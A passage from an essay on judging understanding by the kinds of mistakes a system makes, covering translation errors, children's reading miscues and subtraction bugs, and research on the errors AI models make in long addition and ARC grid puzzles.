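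These translations preserve the structure if the map is the meaning of the text, but break it if the task is to write dialogue for a film set in Cairo. Either map is reasonable, but the tester has to choose one beforehand and check that the graders follow it.

### The dictionary problem

The fluent version of the medicine label doesn't count against the test, because the map correctly classes it as a structure-breaking error. The error is hard to notice because nothing in the English looks wrong, so the grader has to read the German too. A single missing "not" reveals little about the translator, since a tired professional could leave it out. A tester could give the same translator twenty different warnings to translate. The professional would probably get nearly all of them right, while a system that largely ignored negation would get many wrong.

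Word-for-word translation is a more serious objection. A program that looked up each German word in a dictionary would not grasp how the words relate to each other, but it would still produce "Take you this medicine not in, if you pregnant are", which keeps the warning. This counts against the test itself, since the map is right and the error does preserve the meaning. When two languages are similar enough, surface pattern-matching can preserve the structure very often, so a structure-preserving error is weak evidence of competence.

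The tester can fix this by choosing sentences whose separate words give the wrong idea. The German warning "Setzen Sie dieses Arzneimittel nicht ab" means "Do not stop taking this medicine". The dictionary program would produce something like "Set you this medicine not off", which has nothing to do with stopping. A person who understood the German but wrote poor English might produce "A stopping of this medicine must not happen". Both translators' mistakes kept the meaning of the first label, but only the person's mistake keeps the meaning of this one. But a language model may have been trained on thousands of leaflets containing this phrase, so the tester would also need sentences that are unlikely to be in its training data.

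## Have schools tested understanding this way, and did it work?

Schools have tried this in reading and arithmetic. When a child reads aloud, a teacher can check whether a misread word keeps the sentence's meaning, much as raters do with translations. In arithmetic, researchers have looked for the faulty rule behind a pupil's wrong answers.

### "Pony" and "house"

Suppose two children read aloud the sentence "The girl rode the horse home." One says "pony" instead of "horse", and the other says "house". "House" has four of the five letters right, but only "pony" makes sense in the sentence.

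Kenneth Goodman, an American education researcher, began studying such mistakes in 1962. He called them miscues because he believed readers produce them from the same clues in the text as their correct responses. Goodman (1988) recalls in *Reading Miscues* that he published the first complete version of his classification in 1969. His colleagues later developed the Reading Miscue Inventory, a version for teachers.

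The child reads an unfamiliar text aloud, and an adult records every departure from the print. The adult then judges each miscue in several ways and notes whether the child corrected it. A teacher might score three attempts at "horse" like this:

| Child says | Looks or sounds like "horse" | Fits the grammar | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pony" | No | Yes | Mostly |
| "house" | Yes | Yes | No |
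| "horrid" | Partly | No | No |

Goodman's theory is that readers combine clues from letters, grammar and meaning to predict what comes next. On this view, the child who says "pony" is reading fairly well because she is following the story, while the child who says "house" has paid attention to the letters but lost the meaning. The task-relevant structure in this theory is the meaning of the sentence, and errors that preserve it are a sign of a good reader.

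### Do good readers make better mistakes?

In *Oral Reading Miscues and Their Relation to Silent Reading Comprehension in Children*, Dennis, Bryant and Calhoon (2016) compared 36 American pupils with learning disabilities to 36 pupils of the same age, sex and ethnicity without them. They sorted the pupils' miscues into the categories of a standard reading test. The table shows each category's average share of a pupil's miscues.

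| Type of miscue | Pupils with learning disabilities | Pupils without |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| Same grammatical role | 7.9% | 13.8% |
| Similar letters or sounds | 59.2% | 43.5% |
| More than one of these | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| Corrected by the pupil | 12.3% | 12.9% |

The differences are in the direction Goodman's theory predicts, but they are too small for a single miscue to be good evidence about a pupil. A miscue in the "similar meaning" category multiplies the odds that the pupil has no learning disability by only about 1.4.

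The category for miscues of more than one type also mixes miscues that keep the meaning with miscues that don't. It would include both "pony", which keeps the meaning and the grammar, and "house", which keeps the letters and the grammar. We therefore can't tell from these figures what share of either group's miscues kept the meaning.

As in image recognition, the share of a child's miscues that are of one kind can mislead, because it depends on how many other miscues the child makes. A teacher would learn more from counting each kind of miscue per 1,000 words.

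Dennis and colleagues say their study's most significant limitation was that they didn't control how hard the texts were. Pupils read a series of passages that could range from easy to frustrating, and better readers would normally get further. The text also affects which miscues people make. Altwerger and Goodman (1981), in *Studying Text Difficulty through Miscue Analysis*, investigated why different readers make the same miscue at the same point.

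Lang (2018), in *A comparison of the reading miscues of older struggling readers*, dealt with this problem by comparing 26 older struggling readers with 13 younger children making normal progress. All were New Zealand children who read at the level of a typical eight-year-old. The struggling readers' miscues were about as similar to the printed words in letters and sounds as the younger children's, but a larger share broke the grammar or the meaning. This is better evidence for Goodman's theory because reading level can't easily explain the difference, though the groups were small.

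Miscues also seem to be related to how well children understand a passage. Beebe found that corrected miscues and miscues that fitted the text jointly accounted for 38% of the variation in reading performance. Only the miscues that didn't fit the text detracted from understanding.

All these results depend on adults agreeing about which miscues keep the meaning. VirtualEduc's *Miscue Analysis Concerns* cites a 1982 review by Donald Leu, who found serious reliability problems, mostly because the categories were ambiguously defined. For example, "pony" keeps the meaning of the sentence about riding home, but not if the story is about a girl who has outgrown her pony and wants a horse.

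Dennis and colleagues did much better. Their raters agreed on 95.6% of the miscues they checked, whereas raters assigning categories at random in the proportions above would have agreed on only about a third. But the raters included the researchers themselves, one of whom had helped write the test, so a teacher with a class of thirty may not be as consistent.

### Guessing a word that you can't read

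The psychologist Keith Stanovich had a different explanation for mistakes like "pony". A child who can't work out "horse" from its letters may still guess from "rode" that the word names an animal. She uses the context to compensate for a missing skill. A skilled reader recognises the word so quickly that she doesn't need to guess.

Gersten, Keating and Irvin (1995), quoted by VirtualEduc, used Stanovich's research to explain why two decades of work on miscues had produced little valid teaching practice. They wrote that proficient readers consistently identify words by their sounds and not by context. If so, a teacher who praises "pony" as good reading may be encouraging a habit the child needs to outgrow.

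This can be true even though Lang found that weak readers' miscues fit the context less often, because a child can rely on context more and still get less help from it. For example, a child who misreads "rode" as "road" loses the clue that the next noun is something to ride. Devine found that better non-native readers' miscues fitted the grammar and meaning far more often, but that these readers also distinguished letters and sounds more finely. So a reader whose miscues make sense isn't necessarily using meaning in place of letters.

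"Pony" is therefore reasonable evidence that the child is following the story, but poor evidence that she can read the word. A teacher could check whether she can read it by showing her "horse" on a card by itself, or by giving her a sentence whose context suggests the wrong word, such as "In her dream, the girl rode the house home." A child who depends on context would probably say "horse". This is the same approach as choosing German warnings that a dictionary program would get wrong.

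Goodman's first study found that children read words more easily in a story than in a list, and other researchers challenged this. In the Reading Hall of Fame's *Biography from the History of Reading Sig group*, he attributes the dispute to different paradigms about the role of context. I think the two sides also differ on which structure a mistake should preserve. If the task is to follow a story, that structure is the meaning, and a child who reads "horse" as "pony" preserves it. Turning print into words depends on letters and sounds instead, so "house" is the closer mistake. A child reading the name of an unfamiliar medicine has to rely on letters and sounds, because the context can't supply the name.

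Dennis and colleagues defend miscue analysis as an addition to measures of speed and accuracy. They also warn against overinterpreting a single miscue. If a pupil reads "take" as "tack", they advise the teacher to check whether the pupil misreads other words with a silent "e" before planning a lesson on them.

In 2016 they described the method as still popular and widely used, and the argument about it has continued. Hempenstall, a long-standing critic, has collected material on it from 2020 to 2025 on the website of an institute that promotes a rival way of teaching.

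### Wrong answers that follow a rule

A pupil who answers 53 − 27 with 34 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column. In the units column she took 3 from 7, when she should have borrowed a ten and taken 7 from 13. If this is her rule, she will answer 62 − 38 with 36 instead of 24. She will also get 58 − 23 right, because it needs no borrowing.

In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described BUGGY, a computer program for studying such faulty rules, which they called bugs. Brown and VanLehn explained in *Repair Theory* (1980) that a bug predicts which questions a pupil will get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers. They accepted that a pupil had a bug only if it could account for a whole test. They distinguished bugs from slips, which are unintended mistakes such as writing 5 for 13 − 7.

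A random two-digit guess has a 1 in 90 chance of matching the prediction for 62 − 38. A few matches are therefore strong evidence that the pupil is following this rule, but not that she understands subtraction.

Suppose we ask pupils for both 53 − 24 and 53 − 27, and use a structure map that returns which answer is larger. Taking away more should leave less, and the right answers are 29 and 26. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger gets 31 and 34, so taking away three more leaves her with three more. A pupil who borrows correctly but thinks that 13 − 7 is 5 gets 29 and 25. Her slip may never recur, but it keeps the two answers in the right order, which the first pupil's systematic error reverses.

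VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, says he studied written arithmetic partly because its procedures are "virtually meaningless for the learner". He writes that most young pupils have only a dim idea of how borrowing relates to tens and units. This let him study how they learn a procedure with little interference from what they already know about the world.

Some bugs come from shortcuts in the teaching. Every American curriculum that VanLehn knew of introduced borrowing with two-column sums, such as 65 − 19, where the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one. A pupil who learns to borrow from the leftmost column gets all of these sums right, so her answers can't reveal the mistake. When she reaches 365 − 109, she borrows from the 3 instead of the 6 and gets 166 instead of 256.

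### How many mistakes did bugs explain?

VanLehn used DEBUGGY, a later version of the program, to analyse 1,147 subtraction tests. Pupils made at least one error on 1,035 of them. DEBUGGY explained 36% of these tests by one or more bugs, sometimes with slips as well, and 23% by slips alone. It couldn't explain the other 41%. VanLehn doesn't report what share of individual errors the bugs explained.

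Taking the smaller digit from the larger was by far the most common bug, and by itself explained 103 of the 375 tests with bugs. The program found 134 different bugs or combinations of bugs, 99 of which occurred only once.

Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs of this kind failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. VanLehn thought the program failed in his data mainly because pupils made too many slips for it to find a pattern. When he analysed 134 of the tests by hand, the unexplained share fell from 33% to 8%. He admitted that a person may hope to find bugs that fit the theory, and he used the program's stricter diagnoses to test the theory.

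The 134 tests came from 67 pupils who took two closely matched tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between. This let VanLehn check whether they repeated the same kinds of mistake.

| Pattern over the two tests | Pupils |
|---|---|
| No errors | 3 |
| Correct method, with slips | 32 |
| Same bugs on both days, apart from slips | 3 |
| Stuck at the same points, but got past them in different ways | 12 |
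| Stuck at some points on one day but not the other | 13 |
| Unexplained | 4 |

Of the 28 pupils in the three rows with bugs or sticking points, only 3 made errors that the same set of bugs, plus some slips, could explain on both days. A teacher who diagnosed a bug on the first day would often have been wrong about what the pupil would write on the second.

Brown and VanLehn's explanation is that a pupil who gets stuck improvises a way to continue. For example, a pupil who has never learned to borrow from a zero gets stuck on 507 − 28. She needs to borrow for the units column, but the next digit is 0, so she can't take 1 from it.

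- **She skips that step.** She turns the 7 into 17 without taking anything from the next column, and writes 9 in the units. For the tens, she borrows from the 5 and takes 2 from 10. Her answer is 489.
- **She borrows from the 5 instead.** It becomes 4, and she again writes 9 in the units. For the tens she has to borrow from it once more, which leaves 3. Her answer is 389.

The right answer is 479. If she writes 489 one day and 389 the next, both answers come from the same gap in her knowledge, even though she appears to have replaced one bug with another. InstructionalDesign.org's *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)* quotes VanLehn repeating this explanation in 1990, when he described the pupil's underlying procedure as stable but incomplete.

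Researchers observed pupils switching between bugs only after the theory had predicted it. VanLehn's computer model of how pupils learn also generated six bugs that he and two other analysts had missed, and all six turned up in a second look at the tests. But the model generated only 25 of the 76 bugs in the data, plus 24 that no pupil had shown.

The stability results suggest that a tester should look for where a pupil gets stuck, as well as the rule that fits her answers. Twelve of the 67 pupils changed their answers but got stuck in the same places. The pupil who wrote 489 and then 389 needs to learn how to borrow from a zero, and a teacher could discover this by giving her several problems that require it alongside others that need only ordinary borrowing.

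## What kinds of mistakes do AI models make on tasks with a known rule?

In arithmetic and in puzzles with an exact rule, researchers can compare every wrong answer with the answer the rule gives, as VanLehn did with pupils' subtraction. Sorting errors therefore requires much less judgement than it does in translation, where two competent raters can disagree about whether a sentence has kept its meaning. Researchers still have to choose which part of the rule counts as the structure.

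### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI systems on adding two random numbers of the same length, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt asked for just the answer. The models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Six answered without tools, and all six became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Most already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. The seventh, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, did far better. It made mistakes when it didn't use the code or miscopied the result.

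Adding two numbers on paper requires lining them up and carrying a one whenever a column reaches ten. Bie and colleagues wrote a test for mistakes in each step.

The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum produced by shifting the second number one to ten places left or right. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but a model that shifts the second number one place to the left adds 1234560 instead and gets 1790115. The researchers ignored the later digits because a model that has made one mistake tends to make more. There are 20 possible shifts and about a million possibilities for the first six digits, so a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

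The test for a wrong carry uses the first wrong digit from the left (the order in which models write the answer) and the sum of the column to its right. The model has carried when it shouldn't have if that column adds up to exactly 9 and the digit is one too high, and it has missed a carry if the column adds up to exactly 10 and the digit is one too low. For example, the units in 10 + 19 add up to 9, so there is no carry and the answer is 29. A model that answers with a number in the thirties has carried by mistake.

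Bie and colleagues call these "close carry" errors. A random wrong digit would pass this test about 2% of the time, which is more often than a random answer would pass the first one. About 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10, and only one of the nine possible wrong digits fits.

Both figures are far below the observed rates. Claude Opus 4.1's wrong sums fitted one of the two kinds of error 87.9% of the time, compared with 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lowest share was 55.6%, for Gemma 3 27B. Some models also gave answers that were far too long, sometimes running to thousands of digits.

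Misalignment seems to be linked to tokens, the chunks in which a model receives text. GPT-5 receives a long number in groups of three digits, and it was noticeably more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three, which leaves no extra digits at the end. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to group digits in the same way, most often shifted a number by three places, the width of one group. The Gemini and Gemma models receive one digit at a time and usually shifted by one place. But leftover digits can't be the whole cause, because the models that receive single digits tended to misalign numbers more often.

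The carry errors looked more like random slips. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. It would get every close carry right 82% of the time in a 50-digit sum, which has about ten of them, and 67% of the time in a 100-digit sum, which has about twenty. To test this pattern on real models, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many the model got right before its first mistake. The counts were close to what independent slips would produce, especially for Gemma, though several models were less likely to fail at the last carry.

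A tester who knows that a model makes carry errors that leave its answer close to correct can say where in a sum the model might fail, but not whether it will. These errors are therefore less predictable than a pupil's subtraction bug, which lets a tester predict the exact wrong answer to the next question.

### What a wrong carry keeps and a shifted number loses

Place value, which matches units with units and tens with tens, is an obvious structure map for addition. A wrong carry preserves this structure, but misaligning the numbers breaks it. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were wrong carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest share of explained errors, but most of them broke the structure. The tests show that its errors were systematic, although that alone is little evidence of whether it understood addition.

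A map based on the rough size of the answer separates mistakes less cleanly, because the same kind of mistake can change the size a little or a lot. A wrong carry in the middle of a 50-digit sum changes the total by a negligible proportion, but a missed carry in 11 + 19 can turn 30 into 20. When adding 123456 and 555555, shifting 555555 three places to the left gives 555678456, which is about 800 times too large. Shifting 123456 one place instead gives 1790115, which is less than three times too large and would pass a crude check that two six-digit numbers must add up to less than two million.

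An answer with more correct digits can also be further from the right answer in value. If the right answer is 437, then 537 has only one wrong digit but is off by 100, while 399 has every digit wrong but is off by only 38. The answer 399 would be more useful to someone checking whether they could afford a £437 bill.

Language models have often made arithmetic mistakes in which only one digit is wrong. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama 3 8B to add between four and eight numbers. About 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often one other than the units. They also asked it which of two numbers was larger, using pairs such as 121 and 171 that differ in one digit. A person with a sense of size finds it easier to compare numbers that are hundreds apart, but Llama did worst on those pairs. It got 8% of them wrong, compared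 with 3% when the tens differed and 6% when the units did.

The researchers attribute this to the model storing numbers digit by digit. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read numbers from the model's internal state. Probes that read each digit separately recovered the whole number about 91% of the time, while a probe for its overall value almost never did. When the researchers altered one stored digit, the model's answer changed exactly as intended 10–15% of the time, compared with under 1% when they altered the overall value.

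If this explanation is right, a wrong answer whose digits are close to the correct ones reflects how the model stores numbers, so it isn't good evidence for or against the model understanding addition.

Results from October 2026 show that wrong answers can also be close in value to the right ones. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. The wrong answers from one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by an average of only 1.1%. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave had the same parity (even or odd) as the right one in 92.7% of cases. The chance rate is 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one.

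The units digit needed a different chance rate because a product is odd only when both numbers are odd. Three-quarters of the correct answers were therefore even, and the model's answers were mostly even too. Random guesses with the same share of even answers would be right about odd or even 79.1% of the time, so the model's 89.8% is much less impressive than it looks.

The pattern in the tens digit is far too strong to be chance, and it is evidence about how the model represents numbers. The 1.1% figure is a more useful test of whether the model's mistakes preserve task-relevant structure, because people who multiply two numbers rarely need to know whether the tens digit is odd. Bolton and colleagues also found the pattern by examining the errors, so it can't serve as a structure map fixed in advance.

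### Slips in a long calculation

A model that carries when it shouldn't might not know the rule for carrying, or it might know the rule but apply it unreliably. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for the second explanation, based on a study of Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. Together they are worth 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds, so the correct carry into the hundreds column is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the 1.51 with a little random noise and then drops the fraction. The noise does no harm here, because any estimate between 1 and 2 gives the correct carry. In 123 + 152 + 124, the tens digits and the units digits each add up to 9, so they are worth 0.99 hundreds and the correct carry is 0. An overestimate of just 0.01 would change the carry to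 1.

The theory predicts that errors will cluster where the push is close to a whole number, and they did. At the noise level the researchers estimated, a push of 0.99 would cause a wrong carry about 42% of the time, and a push of 0.9 about 2% of the time.

They then used probes to read the model's column total and its estimate of the carry. When the digit the model wrote didn't fit either, they replaced it with one that did. This corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. When they supplied the true carry and took only the column total from the model, accuracy reached 96.0%. The model was evidently much better at adding up a column than at working out the carry.

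Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found something similar in Gemma 2 2B, a small model, when it added three-digit numbers. Using probes on the model's internal state, they could identify the first digit of the correct answer over 90% of the time. The model got about half of these sums wrong, so the probes must have identified the correct digit in roughly 80% or more of those cases.

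The probes could read the two numbers at an early stage of the model's processing but the sum only at a late one, which suggests that the model was doing most of the addition. If the probes were doing it themselves, this result would be meaningless. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the model holds partial and noisy information about the right answer.

These studies support the view that a wrong carry can be a performance error by a model with some competence at addition. However, they concern small models, and when Bolton and colleagues fitted the theory of noisy carrying to multiplication errors, it fit worse than a flat line.

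Slips may also explain why models can seem to lose their grasp of a task once it becomes long. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors build up along a task and spoil the answer once their total crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, a model completes a task of length c correctly with probability

1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where r is a noise rate. If r is 0.0001, the model is right 98% of the time at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. From the outside, it would look as if the model understood short tasks and not long ones, though the noise rate is the same throughout.

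The full formula fitted nearly all the results from about 200,000 prompts, which tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between towers, and its prompt gave an explicit rule for choosing each disk. The models still failed as the number of moves grew, so the lack of a method can't have been the reason.

The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy rose and fell erratically as the numbers got longer. The formula did fit when the prompt made the model follow one fixed method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which is a different kind of fault from noise. Even where the formula fits, that doesn't prove what causes the errors, since they got about as good a fit by assuming that noise builds up more slowly.

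Other evidence points to a shortcut. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that three versions of a model, taken from different stages of training, got 96.8–100% of sums right when a carry ran through every digit, but only 65.6–73.8% when the digits suggested carrying without forming a long chain. A model that carried whenever the digits looked large would produce this result. If slips had built up with each carry, the long chains should have been the hardest.

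A wrong carry alone doesn't show whether a model slipped while applying the rule or used a shortcut. To tell which, a tester would need to choose sums on which a slip and a shortcut would produce different errors, such as sums with long chains of carries alongside misleading digits.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the strongest current models. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey from August, still lists adding large integers among the tasks that frontier models get wrong. In practice, a model that can run code rarely needs to add long numbers without it.

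### Matching a wrong answer to a wrong rule

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles in which the solver has to discover the rule, whereas everyone knows the rule for addition in advance. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell.

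In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. In the most frequent wrong answer, the rightmost shape was red instead. That pattern fits the first two examples but not the third.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for the faulty rule behind thousands of such answers, given by people and by two language models. Their method has five steps:

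1. They start with a short computer program that carries out the right rule. People had already written these for 400 puzzles, and a language model wrote them for 361 more.
2. They set aside wrong answers that probably don't come from a faulty rule. These include blank grids, copies of a grid shown in the puzzle, and near misses, which have only one or two wrong cells in a grid of ten or more.
3. They show another language model, Gemini, the right program and one wrong answer. Gemini proposes changes to a few lines, at most eight, that would make the program produce that answer. It gets 15 tries.
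4. They delete any lines that no longer affect the result.
5. They run each altered program and keep it only if it reproduces the wrong answer, with at most two cells different.

For the puzzle about the red shape, the original program needs only one change, to pick the rightmost shape instead of the least common one. Gemini can propose any program, but a program is kept only if it produces the answer that somebody gave.

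The method captured 49.1% of people's 7,402 wrong attempts, 51.5% of Qwen3.5-27B's, and between 54.4% and 62.8% of GPT-OSS-120B's, depending on how much reasoning the model did before answering. For people, the altered programs were on average about three line changes away from the correct one.

An AI classifier then sorted the altered programs by what had changed. The table gives the results for people on the 400 puzzles with programs written by hand.

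| Error class | What goes wrong | Share of captured errors |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute misselection | A step depends on the wrong feature, such as position when it should be rarity | 45.2% |
| Partial program | One or more steps are missing | 11.9% |
| Transformation misselection | The right parts of the grid get the wrong kind of change, such as a new colour when they should be mirrored | 10.8% |
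| Scope restriction | The rule covers only some of the parts it should | Under 5% |
| Operator confusion | A similar operation replaces the right one, such as turning the wrong way | Under 5% |
| Sequencing | The right steps come in the wrong order | Under 5% |
| Boundary precision | A quantity is off by one | Under 5% |
| Unclassifiable | The altered program has no recognisable relation to the right one | 22.3% |

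An error can count as captured whether or not it preserves the task's structure. This includes both an off-by-one program, which keeps nearly all of the right rule, and an unclassifiable program, which keeps no recognisable part of it. The largest class is hard to place because making the rightmost shape red keeps the idea that one shape is special but loses the reason why. A tester would have to decide beforehand which of these the map should return.

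The error classes are also somewhat uncertain, because different changes can produce the same grid. LeGris and colleagues planted 148 errors of known classes. The whole method identified the right class for at most 76% of them.

Some wrong answers may not reflect poor reasoning, because the solver's program reproduces every example in the puzzle and disagrees with the official rule only on the new grid. Such programs produced about 1.7% of people's captured errors, 7.3% of Qwen's, and 1.1% of those from GPT-OSS with the least reasoning. A count of wrong answers therefore slightly understates how well the better model reasons.

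### Simpler rules, and a check on the method

The altered programs were shorter than the correct ones. This could mean that people settle for simpler rules, but the method also favours short programs, because it replaces lines without adding any and then deletes those that no longer matter.

To measure this bias, the researchers ran the same procedure with the correct grid as its target. On the puzzles with hand-written programs, the programs it produced were 5.2% shorter than the originals, while the programs that reproduced people's errors were 19.1% shorter. The method's bias doesn't explain the difference of 13.9 percentage points.

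The language models simplified too. On 56 puzzles that people and every version of the models sometimes got wrong, the extra shortening was 11.9 percentage points for Qwen, 18.6 for GPT-OSS with the most reasoning, and 29.3 for GPT-OSS with the least. LeGris and colleagues suggest that both people and models settle for a good-enough rule when finding a better one would take more effort.

About a fifth of people's captured errors support this more directly, because they came from programs that fitted only some of the examples. These programs fitted the first examples more often than the last. People may have stopped checking early, or the puzzles' designers may have put the easier examples first.

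### Do better solvers make better mistakes?

LeGris and colleagues gave each model the same 400 puzzles ten times. The table lists the results by accuracy, alongside people's results on the same puzzles. It gives near misses as a share of all wrong grids, captured errors as a share of the wrong grids left after the second step, and unclassifiable errors as a share of captured errors. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, combines near misses with the captured errors that the classifier could relate to the right rule, as a share of all wrong grids.

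| Solver | Accuracy | Near misses | Captured | Unclassifiable | Near the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 10.6% | 51.5% | 9.6% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 7.3% | 54.4% | 9.7% | 50% |
| People | 59.9% | 4.4% | 52.4% | 22.3% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 4.2% | 59.3% | 22.8% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 2.0% | 62.8% | 33.4% | 36% |

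As the proposal predicts, more accurate solvers made more near misses and fewer unclassifiable errors, and people fit the pattern on both measures. Among the models, however, the more accurate ones had a smaller share of captured errors, partly because the method had already set aside near misses, which are the best kind of error. A tester who looked only at the share of captured errors would conclude that weaker models make better mistakes.

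The last column corrects for this, and the remaining difference is modest. If an error is near the right rule, the odds that it came from Qwen rather than GPT-OSS at low effort go up by a factor of only about 1.4. The two models' accuracies differ by more than a factor of three, so a tester would learn far more from how many mistakes a model makes than from what kind they are.

The three rows for GPT-OSS describe one model with different amounts of reasoning. Its competence, meaning what it could do with enough time, was the same in all three, but the share of unclassifiable errors rose from 9.7% to 33.4% as the reasoning got shorter. The kind of error therefore depended on how much the model reasoned as well as on its competence. Lörscher's students likewise made errors in German that didn't reflect how well they knew the language.

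### Telling people's errors from models' errors

LeGris and colleagues also used the altered programs to test whether people and models make different kinds of mistakes. They trained classifiers to predict whether an error came from a person or a model, based on how often its altered program used each of 160 basic operations compared with the correct program.

They scored the classifiers by ROC-AUC, the measure also used for the pneumonia networks. Here it is the chance that a classifier given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle correctly picks out the model's. Guessing again scores 0.5.

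When all the models' errors were pooled, the classifiers told the two apart somewhat better than guessing, scoring between 0.65 and 0.69. They did best with GPT-OSS at low effort, scoring 0.74 to 0.77. For Qwen and for GPT-OSS at high effort, which were both more accurate than people, the classifiers scored 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing.

Better models make fewer mistakes for a classifier to learn from, so these results do not establish that models' mistakes become more human-like as the models improve. The classifier had 991 errors from GPT-OSS at low effort to train on, but only 197 from Qwen. LeGris and colleagues also warn against attributing the differences to accuracy alone.

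People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. Models' success rates on each puzzle correlated with people's at only 0.30 to 0.34, but with each other's at 0.49 to 0.82. A model can therefore make human-like errors on puzzles that people find easy.

### Does the kind of mistake add anything to the score?

About half of the errors that LeGris and colleagues analysed remain unexplained. Their method searches only for rules close to the right one and can't add lines, so it will usually miss an elaborate rule that a solver came up with. The unexplained errors may or may not come from coherent rules, so they shouldn't all be counted as structure-breaking.

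The finding that the method captured half of a model's errors also needs a chance rate for comparison. The method's control used correct grids, which measures its bias towards short programs but not how easily it captures a wrong answer. A tester could run the method on plausible wrong grids that nobody had produced by following a rule, such as the rule of a similar-looking puzzle. If it captured 40% of those, capturing half of a model's errors would mean little. Trying every possible single-line change to a program captured about a quarter of people's errors, but it required more than 16 million programs.

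The trend in the table is based on people and two models, one of them tested at three levels of effort. Neither model was among the strongest of late 2026, and the most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles. With so few cases, it's hard to tell whether the kind of error provides any information that accuracy doesn't.

Multiplication provides a counterexample to the idea that the kind of error simply follows accuracy. The table shows results from Bolton and colleagues.

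| Model | Right answers | Wrong tens digits that are correctly odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

The most accurate model shows a much weaker pattern than the second most accurate. So the kind of error a model makes provides information that its score doesn't, though in this case the information is about a feature that doesn't matter to the task.

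The errors in addition are more useful, because we can use them to predict where a model will fail next. Suppose two models each get 80% of 50-digit sums right, one because it gets carries wrong when a column adds up to 9 or 10, and the other because it misaligns the numbers. If we give both models 50-digit sums without such columns, the first should get nearly all of them right, while the second should still get about 80% right.

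## Can surface pattern-matching produce mistakes that keep the structure?

The case for judging understanding by mistakes has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When competent systems make mistakes, the mistakes mostly preserve the structure.
2. When surface pattern-matchers make mistakes, the mistakes mostly break it.
3. So a structure-preserving error is evidence of competence.

The evidence from people and puzzle-solving models modestly supports the premise about competent systems, but the premise about pattern-matchers is easier to attack. A program that translated a German medicine label by looking up each word in a dictionary would keep the warning without understanding German. If pattern-matchers often preserve structure in this way, a structure-preserving error could come from one of them about as easily as from a competent system, and the conclusion fails.

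### A machine that gives the nearest answer

Suppose a cooking helpline runs on a machine that stores questions with their answers. Given a new question, the machine finds the stored question that looks most like it and gives that question's answer. It has five questions about roasting a chicken, for weights of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 kg. The cook who wrote the answers allowed 40 minutes per kilogram plus 20 minutes, but the machine doesn't contain this rule.

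A caller has a 1.9 kg chicken, which needs 96 minutes. The nearest stored question is about a 2 kg chicken, so the machine's answer is 100 minutes, which is wrong, but the chicken will still turn out fine. Every chicken between 1 kg and 3 kg is within 250 grams of a stored one, so the machine is never more than 10 minutes off. If the structure map allows any time within 10 minutes of the right one, all of the machine's mistakes in this range preserve the structure. A cook who knew the rule but forgot to add the 20 minutes would get 76 and undercook the chicken.

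Under the invented figure used earlier, competent systems preserve the structure in 80% of their errors. The machine preserves it in all of its errors, so each structure-preserving error would be weak evidence against competence, multiplying the odds of competence by 0.8.

The machine does well because similar questions about chickens have similar answers, and it fails where they don't. For example, a caller might say that a 2 kg chicken has been in the oven for an hour and ask how much longer it needs. The right answer is 40 minutes, but the machine would probably match the question to the one about a 2 kg chicken and say 100 minutes.

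### Block's machine

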